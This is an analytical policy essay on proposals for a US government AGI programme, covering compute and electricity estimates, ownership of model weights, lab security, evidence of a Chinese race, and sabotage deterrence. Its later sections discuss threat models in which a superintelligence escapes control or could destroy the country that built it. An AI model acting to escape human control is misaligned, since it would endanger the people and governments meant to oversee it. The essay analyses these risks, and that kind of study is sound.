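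- **A "DX" rating.** The defence secretary would give AI the highest priority in the system that the government runs under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a lab or data centre with this rating could get scarce chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

Both measures would mainly have helped existing companies to grow faster. Neither would have settled who would run the programme, own the models or decide when to release them. A president could have carried out both without creating an organisation like the one General Groves ran. The commission was proposing a race with China, though it is disputed whether China is pursuing AGI, and it gave far more thought to that race than to the design of the programme.

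Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, and he later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state. Palantir stood to benefit from more federal contracts for AI companies, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

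The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a more detailed proposal in January 2025. Its *Memos to the President* recommends several "Manhattan-styled programs" at once, whereas the commission wanted one. A committee of well-known scientists and technologists would spend six months getting them started and report directly to the president. The model for the committee was the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which helped to start work on radar and the atomic bomb.

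The most concrete proposal was an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. A general would lead the project under the president's AI adviser, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that paid for Covid vaccines. The memo argues that using a base would speed up construction and give officials easy access to the system. It also calls for the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying other countries' AGI systems if those systems are used against the United States.

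This was much closer to the wartime project than the commission's plan was, but the memo listed "the nationalization issue" among the questions the government still had to clarify. It also underestimated the cost, saying the country could afford several projects because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". Three government projects that each spent as much on computing as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 would cost about $54 billion a year, well over the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project.

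### What Congress and the commission did next

Congress did not create the programme. The closest it came was requiring the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to set up a committee to study the path to AGI and report by the end of January 2027. The study is about how the Pentagon should prepare for such systems, though it could lead to a programme.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI from Silicon Valley conversations to Aschenbrenner's essay and then to the commission. It claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and therefore argues for deeper government involvement. But it warns that a national project "wouldn't be easy" to set up and secure.

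The commission then turned to other technologies and problems. In its 2025 report, it urged Congress to fund a large national effort on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March 2026, still used the 2024 definition of AGI but was mostly about how Chinese companies gather industrial data by using open AI models in factories. In August the commission's vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said in an interview that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to a Chinese-language summary in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

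USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November. It has one chapter on how China collects and uses data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. None of its ten chapters is about an American AGI programme. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations and names AI, chips and data security as the main themes. AI still matters to the commission, but the race to AGI no longer seems to be its top priority.

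Others in Washington were also asking for something different by then. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that American companies were widely using cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the right price. Its first set of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". A secret government lab would not help, because American businesses want a model they can run and adapt themselves. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) called in June for "a new model of public and private partnership", a much vaguer request than the commission's in 2024.

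### How officials and executives use the comparison

Energy Department officials compare AI to the Manhattan Project more than anyone else does, perhaps because the department runs the laboratories that grew out of it. In 2025 the department posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has described AI as a second Manhattan Project. They use the comparison to convey urgency and to remind people that the national laboratories have done something similar before. Neither the post nor Wright's remarks amounted to a plan for the government to build AGI.

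Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, soon after OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The remark was striking because such a project would either compete with OpenAI or absorb it. But OpenAI kept raising private money and filed for a share sale the same year, so the remark is better evidence of his views on AGI than of what he expects to happen.

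In the same month, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned that technology companies should expect nationalisation if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over its two contract limits, and Palantir was one of the main routes by which the Pentagon used Claude. Karp's warning may prove right, since politicians could find it easy to act against an unpopular industry. It also suits Palantir, which has built its business on working with the military.

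### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the strongest candidate for a US government Manhattan Project for AI. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort by 15 federal agencies, the Energy Department's national laboratories, universities and companies to solve scientific problems with AI.

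Under the order, the Energy Department is building a shared platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers with decades of government research data. Scientists can use the platform to train specialised models, and AI agents can help them design experiments and test hypotheses. The order lists fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

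In July 2026 the administration announced 278 projects and over $5 billion for the mission. Divided equally, the money would give each project about $18 million, which is a good size for a research grant but far too little to train a frontier model. The whole $5 billion would have covered less than four months of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. It is also less than 1% of that year's AI investment in the United States, which was on track to reach nearly $600 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

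The mission also has many goals, and some could be met without bringing AGI any closer, such as designing a better battery material or predicting how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor. The government owns the supercomputers and much of the data, but its laboratories depend on AI companies, which own the best general-purpose models. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among the companies that signed agreements to take part.

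The one serious argument for treating the mission as the start of something larger is that it brings together computing, secure sites, scientists with clearances and working relationships with the frontier labs, all of which a president would need for an AGI programme. The uranium committee of 1939 was also small and unfocused before the army took over. But the laboratories had supercomputers, secrets and industrial partners long before anyone proposed building AGI there, so these resources are weak evidence of what the government intends.

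### Talks about public shares in the labs

Starting in June 2026, Trump reportedly discussed with AI companies whether the government should own part of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of July, nobody had published any details.

The government already had several precedents to follow. It could buy shares, as it did with Intel, or take part of a company's revenue, as it reportedly arranged with Nvidia and AMD in return for permission to export chips to China. It could also ask for a "golden share", like the one it got when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. A golden share gives its owner special powers, such as a veto over major decisions, so it could matter much more for control of a frontier lab than a large ordinary holding. A veto over where a lab trains its models or whom it sells them to could let the government direct part of the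 lab's work while owning almost none of the company.

A Senate bill, S. 4825, goes furthest, requiring certain AI companies to give 50% of their shares, along with votes and board seats, to a public fund overseen by a seven-member commission. This would probably be nationalisation by the definition used here. The companies or their shareholders might well challenge it in court as unconstitutional.

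Even this bill would not create a Manhattan Project-style programme, because its purpose is to pay the public a share of the profits. Several labs would continue to compete, and the fund would gain financially if they all did well. The commission could later use its votes to merge them or give them a common goal, but that would require a separate decision. The industry's own proposals for spreading the gains from AI, including public funds that hold shares in AI companies, are also mainly financial.

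### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework of outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. Because it is voluntary, it mostly asks the companies to supervise themselves. Days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Axios that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility for the risks, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He also called some AI leaders' warnings about existential danger alarmist. Aschenbrenner had expected frightened officials to take charge of AI by about this time, but Bessent was leaving it to the companies.

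Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy, not a military unit or a research programme. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. One of the vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

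The Force's charter, as the Wall Street Journal reported it, is evidence against the idea that intelligence agencies control the labs. Under the charter, industry is mainly responsible for managing risks, and the group is to recommend improvements to the government's response "under existing authorities". A body set up to take over AI development would need new powers and a great deal of money, and press accounts of the Force mention neither. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* also reports that it will not function as a research laboratory. People who suspect that the agencies control the labs may still find Clayton's appointment significant, because he has authority over all the agencies they worry about. He is, however, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator who had been in the job for only two months.

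The Force's main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. It has 120 days, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. The White House can extend the work or move it to another agency. The report could recommend a national AGI programme, but Clayton has so far talked about keeping the country ahead and has not proposed that the state build anything.

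In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its enforcement against the misuse of AI and to act as its contact point for Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office, the CDAO, the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programmes and contracts continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

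These names are confusing because Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one. The government can therefore have a Super Intelligence Office that mostly helps soldiers use existing software. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Anyone searching federal documents for a superintelligence programme will now find hundreds of references to ordinary AI.

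### How the pieces compare with the Manhattan Project

The table compares the wartime project with what the US government had publicly started by December 2026.

| Element | Manhattan Project | US government's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Faster science, wider military use and a lead over China |
| Public money | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | Over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, or about 0.02% of GDP |
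| Central direction | A general in charge of the whole effort | A task force that coordinates agencies; the labs make their own plans |
| Ownership | The plants, the materials and the bombs | Supercomputers and data; companies own the frontier models |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and almost all of Congress | Announced programmes with some classified contracts and tests |

The US has the rhetoric of a Manhattan Project for AI, some coordination and some government money, mostly for scientific research. It lacks central direction, which matters most. The government could spend ten times as much on the Genesis Mission and still not have an AGI programme, because nobody in the mission has the job of building AGI or the authority to tell the labs to work together. If a president gave one official that authority over a few labs, the government would have the core of a programme even if private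 investors kept funding the labs.

A secret AGI programme is unlikely because it would be hard to hide, and a public one would need money from Congress, where the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Some of these leaders are already resisting a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The roundup also reports a push to include stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Such controls would limit private companies' sales abroad and would not require a government laboratory. The new Congress could still take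 up the commission's 2024 proposal, but its leaders have so far shown more interest in investigating AI companies than in giving the president a programme to run.

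## What could a government programme build that companies cannot?

If Congress funded an AGI programme, most of the money would probably go on compute. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimated that by the end of 2027 a national project could train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Companies have since spent far more than the budget the paper assumed, so the government could no longer gain much of a lead just by spending money. It could still force companies to combine their chips on a scale the market has not produced.

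### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as past national projects did. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. Their higher figure, $244 billion, is based on the 0.8% of GDP that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme, although Apollo itself accounted for only about half of NASA's share.

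They then worked out the largest training run that three years of the higher budget could pay for. They measured it in FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Every number in it is an assumption:

- 0.8 is the share of the budget that goes on hardware.
- The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year.
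- 2.2 × 10^10 is the FLOP per second that a dollar bought in 2025, equivalent to about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100.
- 8.64 million is the number of seconds in a 100-day run.
- 0.4 is the fraction of their theoretical top speed that chips reach in practice.
- 2 allows for less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large, which Berg and Ho round to 10,000. Spending the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would pay for a run about 2,800 times as large as GPT-4's.

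Their figure of 27 million chips, measured in H100 equivalents, comes from a separate calculation. They projected Nvidia's sales to American companies, added the chips already in use and assumed that the project would take nearly all of them. The budget calculation gives roughly 17 million. They estimate that the run on 27 million chips would use 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At the speeds in the first calculation, it would be closer to 2 × 10^29, the figure at the start of their article.

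In that version of the estimate, the 27 million chips are ones that American companies would have bought anyway. The government speeds up AI by taking control of those chips, and its own spending does not add to the speedup.

### One run or many

The most important assumption is that nearly all of these chips would be used for a single training run for 100 days. Companies normally divide their chips among experiments, smaller models and customers. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their compute to run models for users. A project that took all the chips would have to shut down services like ChatGPT and Claude for more than three months and give up the revenue.

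Berg and Ho also considered a milder case, in which the project splits its compute between the largest run and other work in the same proportions as the labs do now. Pooling would then give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which they think would bring progress forward by about a year. This figure is more realistic because researchers need compute for experiments before they can risk a very large run. Berg and Ho acknowledge that these steps take time, however much money a project has. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could make the government want such a project while cutting off its supply of them.

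### Electricity

Berg and Ho put the electricity requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure this much. Power companies were planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment. Alternatively, it could enlarge a data-centre site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and requisition power from nearby plants. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

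Berg and Ho's power estimate is probably too low. They multiplied the chips' power by 0.4, the same fraction they used for speed, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed usually draws much more than 40% of its full power. Without that step, the requirement would be 18.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI also suggest a higher number. At the end of 2025, the company had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts, or about 15 after two more years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho assumed. A project could find the power more easily by spreading the run across several sites, but electricity might limit a single site well before chips did.

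### What private spending has changed

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about three times Berg and Ho's higher budget, although not all of it will be spent on American AI.

The United States could also have the chips a year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and expected the total to roughly triple in 2026. If it did, the United States would need only 45% of the world's chips to have 27 million.

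If the government now added 0.4% of GDP, or about $130 billion a year, that would add about 18% to what the four companies spend. Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and at that rate they would add the same amount themselves in less than four months. Some of the public money would just raise the price of chips that companies are already competing for.

Public money would matter more if private finance ran short, and there are signs that it might. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of negative $45.2 billion, down from positive $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in, according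 to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The government could help without running a lab. If investors stopped covering the difference, it could pay to keep construction going. It could also promise to buy chips years in advance, an idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which would make it safer for Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC to expand.

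Pooling chips would still bring a real gain, although companies have begun to do some of this themselves by renting from rivals. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

### What only a state can supply

A government can open public land, waive environmental rules, override local zoning and redirect electricity. If electricity is scarcer than Berg and Ho thought, these powers could matter more than the money. A government could use them to help private labs as easily as its own project.

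A government's power to compel others is harder to share with a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might use the Defense Production Act to give one project so many of the advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

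A government can also protect companies from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Rival labs that agreed to share chips, divide up research or slow down together could face lawsuits. AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can cooperate on safety, a request that Townhall calls "dubious". The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. A full merger of the leading labs would probably need an act of Congress.

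Counter-intelligence is the best argument for involving the state. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and only the top two are meant to stop a determined foreign government. No lab had reached the third level in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Some labs have probably improved since then, but a company can't check job applicants against intelligence files or find out what foreign spies are planning. It also can't normally refuse to hire non-citizens unless the government requires it to.

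Classified data is a smaller advantage. Nuclear test results, intercepted messages and satellite images would help train specialised models and test whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. But general-purpose models learn mostly from text and code that companies can already get, so classified data would probably add little to an attempt to build AGI.

### What a government lab would lack

Federal pay rules cap most salaries at around $200,000 a year, while Meta offered some researchers far larger pay packages in 2025. A contractor can pay more than the civil service, as the one at Los Alamos does, but Congress might object to paying a researcher tens of millions of dollars.

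The working conditions would also put people off. Staff with security clearances may have to answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. They often work without their phones in windowless secure rooms, which Belfield compares to working in a shipping container. He expects such rules to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. The government would therefore have to give up some speed for security, its main advantage.

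Slow purchasing would also handicap a public project. Belfield thinks it would have to wait for the next generation of chips, because companies would already have ordered the current one. His model for a joint project is the F-35 fighter, which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. By contrast, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months.

A secret lab would also have no paying customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which helps pay for its next models. Its users also find faults that its staff have missed. Companies are currently helping the government with compute. Townhall reports that several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth to the Genesis Mission.

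### Who would own it and hold the weights?

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts what kind of project would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming it is built in the United States by 2035. They counted a project as government-led if officials decide when training starts and stops and the government receives the finished model. On average, the participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. The table divides that figure among the forms of government-led project they considered and adds two forms that the question did not cover.

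| Form | Owner | Funder | Control of the weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state laboratory | The government, sometimes with a contractor running it | Taxpayers | The government | 4%, plus 4% if it takes over a company's project midway |
| One favoured company | Its shareholders | The government, perhaps with investors | The government can use its copy freely; the company may keep another | 9%, plus 3% if the law forces the company to take part |
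| Several labs under contract | Their shareholders, the state or both | The government and investors | The government decides how to use the model; contracts settle the labs' rights | 14% |
| Partnership with allies | Member states and companies | The same | Mainly the US, or divided among members | Not asked |
| Rules on compute | Shareholders | Investors | The company, within limits on release | Not government-led |

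These percentages are rough. The participants' uncertainty range for the 34% figure averaged 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed their minds.

A state laboratory would give officials the most control. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a board of technical experts has legal power to approve or block each new training run. But a state laboratory would also suffer most from low pay and slow purchasing. Belfield thinks that to take over existing labs, the government would have to spend trillions of dollars buying them at market prices or fight their owners in court.

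If the government backed a single company, it could keep an experienced team on commercial pay. But it would not get the other labs' chips and researchers without also using compulsion. Backing one company would also conflict with Trump's policy of buying from several suppliers.

Combining several labs would pool more computing power, but perhaps less than people expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is at most 2.4 times what OpenAI had alone, and OpenAI's computing power was growing fast enough to reach that total in less than eight months. Adding Google and Meta would help more, though both need many of their chips for advertising and other business.

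An allied partnership would include the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. In Belfield's version, the United States would probably make the final decisions, much as it does with the F-35. Allies could use the model through a central service or let licensed organisations hold copies of its weights.

Forethought's proposal, based on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, would give the allies more power. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions, but releasing a model would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, if this is technically feasible, and would have switches to shut down the data centres.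 The United States would give up a lot of control, so it would probably agree only if it badly needed the allies' chips or money.

Some proposals leave the labs in private hands. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours companies that investors around the world can own, partly because this would be quicker to arrange, which matters if AGI is close. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that generates electricity, in arguing for more public control over computing capacity and electricity. This could deal with the electricity shortage without making the government compete for researchers.

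Rules on compute would require the least public money. Belfield suggests that any company planning a training run above a set size, initially 10^26 FLOP, should have to notify the government. The company might later also have to show that the run is safe, protect the weights, let auditors check its data centres and get permission before releasing the model. A company that refused could lose access to advanced chips. The threshold would become less useful if researchers learned to train dangerous models with much less compute. The government would still have no model of its own and would have to buy one from the labs.

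## Would a government programme make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

A government programme might protect model weights better than a company can, and it could go more slowly if it had no domestic rivals. But it could also alarm China into racing or sabotage, and it would put one president in charge of whatever it built. Both arguments depend on facts that are hard to check, including whether China is trying to build superintelligence.

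### Can the state keep a secret that companies can't?

The security argument has three premises:

1. Whoever has the weights of a superintelligent model would gain an enormous military advantage.
2. Private labs can't stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing them.
3. A government programme could.

If all three are true, the government should take over the most advanced work.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a small firm that studies AI and national security, make the most detailed case for the second premise in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. One thought he could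 destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's head of security said the facility, which had cost about $2 billion, would take at least six months to recover. Cheap add-ons would apparently block the simplest versions of the attack.

The Harrises also found weaknesses in the supply chain. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and keep working when the server is off. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Lab insiders told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and staff at one lab joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab". Insiders also said that some executives had dismissed their own researchers' concerns.

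Outsiders can check very little of this, because almost all the sources are unnamed and much of the technical detail is redacted in the published copy. The Harrises do cite some public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets and Chinese hackers who targeted OpenAI's staff with fake emails. These cases show that China tries to steal from American AI companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, as the Harrises claim. Specialists in attacking buildings would probably find weaknesses in a government site too. The report is good evidence that the labs' security was poor, though the Harrises say most labs had improved it somewhat since their first investigation ended in early 2024.

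One former researcher said that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", which would be surprising if agencies secretly ran them.

The third premise is weaker than the second. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos even though the army ran it, and a single national project would give today's spies one target containing everyone's best work. The Harrises' own findings also weaken the premise. A government project that used the existing supply chain would install the same Chinese parts as the labs, and replacing them would take years. The Harrises want superintelligence to meet the strictest of RAND's five security levels, which a former Israeli cyber operative told them would be "really hard". They also say that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, so a project that excluded them would lose many of the people it needed.

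The government could also improve security without taking over any labs. It could set standards for private data centres, help companies vet their staff, and pay for safer components. The Harrises recommend several steps like these whether or not there is a national project. The security argument is therefore a good reason for the state to help guard the labs, but a much weaker one for it to own or run them.

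The point about a single target doesn't apply to public share ownership, because buying shares in several labs doesn't move their model weights to one place. Some opponents of public ownership use it anyway. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) claims that a public fund with half the shares in several labs would become an irresistible target for hackers.

### Is China racing to AGI?

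The case for racing also has three premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive, perhaps permanent, advantage.
2. China is trying to get there first, or soon will be.
3. A government programme would get the United States there sooner than private labs would.

The third is plausible, because in Berg and Ho's more realistic scenario, pooling the country's chips brings progress forward by about a year, which could matter in a close race.

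Experts disagree about whether the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence, so that the rival could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three researchers, had already questioned whether the winner could dominate the losers.

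The US-China commission relied on the second premise when it called for a Manhattan Project-like programme in 2024. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". But the commission's 793-page report gave almost no evidence for this. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report also contained basic mistakes, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calling the company OpenAI a "closed model". Critics compared the claim about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens.

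China's main public statement of its aims is a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and have an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. These goals sound like ordinary industrial policy, but the plan is older than ChatGPT and would not include a recent secret decision to build AGI.

The Harrises' more recent evidence is that China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure in January 2025, days after OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project. They think this could be the first decisive move towards a national superintelligence strategy. The press reported the investment as $137 billion, but the Harrises value it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. However, the money came from a state-owned bank, which promised to finance the whole AI industry over five years. Even the higher figure is only $55 billion a year, less than a tenth of what four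 American companies planned to spend in 2026. The higher figure also overstates what the money can buy, because Chinese companies pay world prices for imported chips.

More recent evidence doesn't make a Chinese crash programme look much more likely. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The commission's 2026 report concentrated on Chinese data and supply chains. The state fund's small part in DeepSeek's first funding round doesn't look like a national AGI project either. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, as OpenAI does, but this doesn't mean China has a national programme to build it.

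China clearly wants to lead in AI, and its officials interfere in its labs, but there is little public evidence that it runs a central programme to build AGI. A secret programme is possible, but it would need as many chips and researchers as a secret American one, and American export controls would make the chips harder to get. The bigger uncertainty is how China would respond if the United States launched a programme.

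### Would rivals sabotage an American programme?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns against a Manhattan Project for AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. By contrast, Schmidt's own think tank had proposed an AGI computing cluster on a military base two months earlier.

The argument assumes that no major power would wait while a rival built a system that could dominate it, or that might escape control and harm everyone. It also assumes that large data centres are easy to find and damage. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles. So any open bid for dominance would probably fail, and could start a war.

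The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They think the world is already close to MAIM. To keep it stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want governments to cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

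The Harrises' tour supports the second premise, since a country that can disable a $2 billion facility for $20,000 doesn't need missiles. However, they draw almost the opposite conclusion. They want an American project to disrupt its rivals' projects from the start, and to make attacks on its own sites traceable so that it can threaten retaliation. If such threats were credible, rivals would be more reluctant to sabotage the American project, which would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

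There are other reasons to find MAIM more convincing as a warning about how rivals might react than as a plan for keeping the peace. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are often inaccurate. A government might therefore bomb a harmless data centre, or wait too long because progress came suddenly. Sabotage might also delay a rival by only a few months, because copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge would survive.

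A race could be dangerous even if nobody attacked a data centre. Rendall and colleagues worry that a nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with "dead hand", a system for automating a nuclear launch.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence and argues that they are strong reasons against one. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because otherwise other countries would catch up, and it would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

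They argue that three dangers follow:

- **War.** A rival that understood the threat would have good reason to attack before the project finished. The project would be safe only if the rival did not understand, did not know about it or expected to win the race itself. The first contradicts the racers' own assumption, the second is unlikely for such a huge project, and the third means that the United States might lose.
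- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. The sudden leap that the argument requires would leave the least time to find out whether anyone could control it.
- **The end of democracy at home.** The people in charge of the system would be able to overpower their domestic opponents as well as foreign armies. A race to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it.

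They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that nobody races but will race if it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This example uses made-up numbers to show the difference, and higher numbers are better for the United States.

| United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
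|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is above one-half. An agreement with inspections could help by making each side more confident that the other was holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

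But the result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. If that value were 3.9 instead of 3, the United States would have to be about 91% sure that China would hold back before it did the same. If it were more than 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a president who thought it very unlikely and expected to avoid a war could accept their reasoning and still prefer to race.

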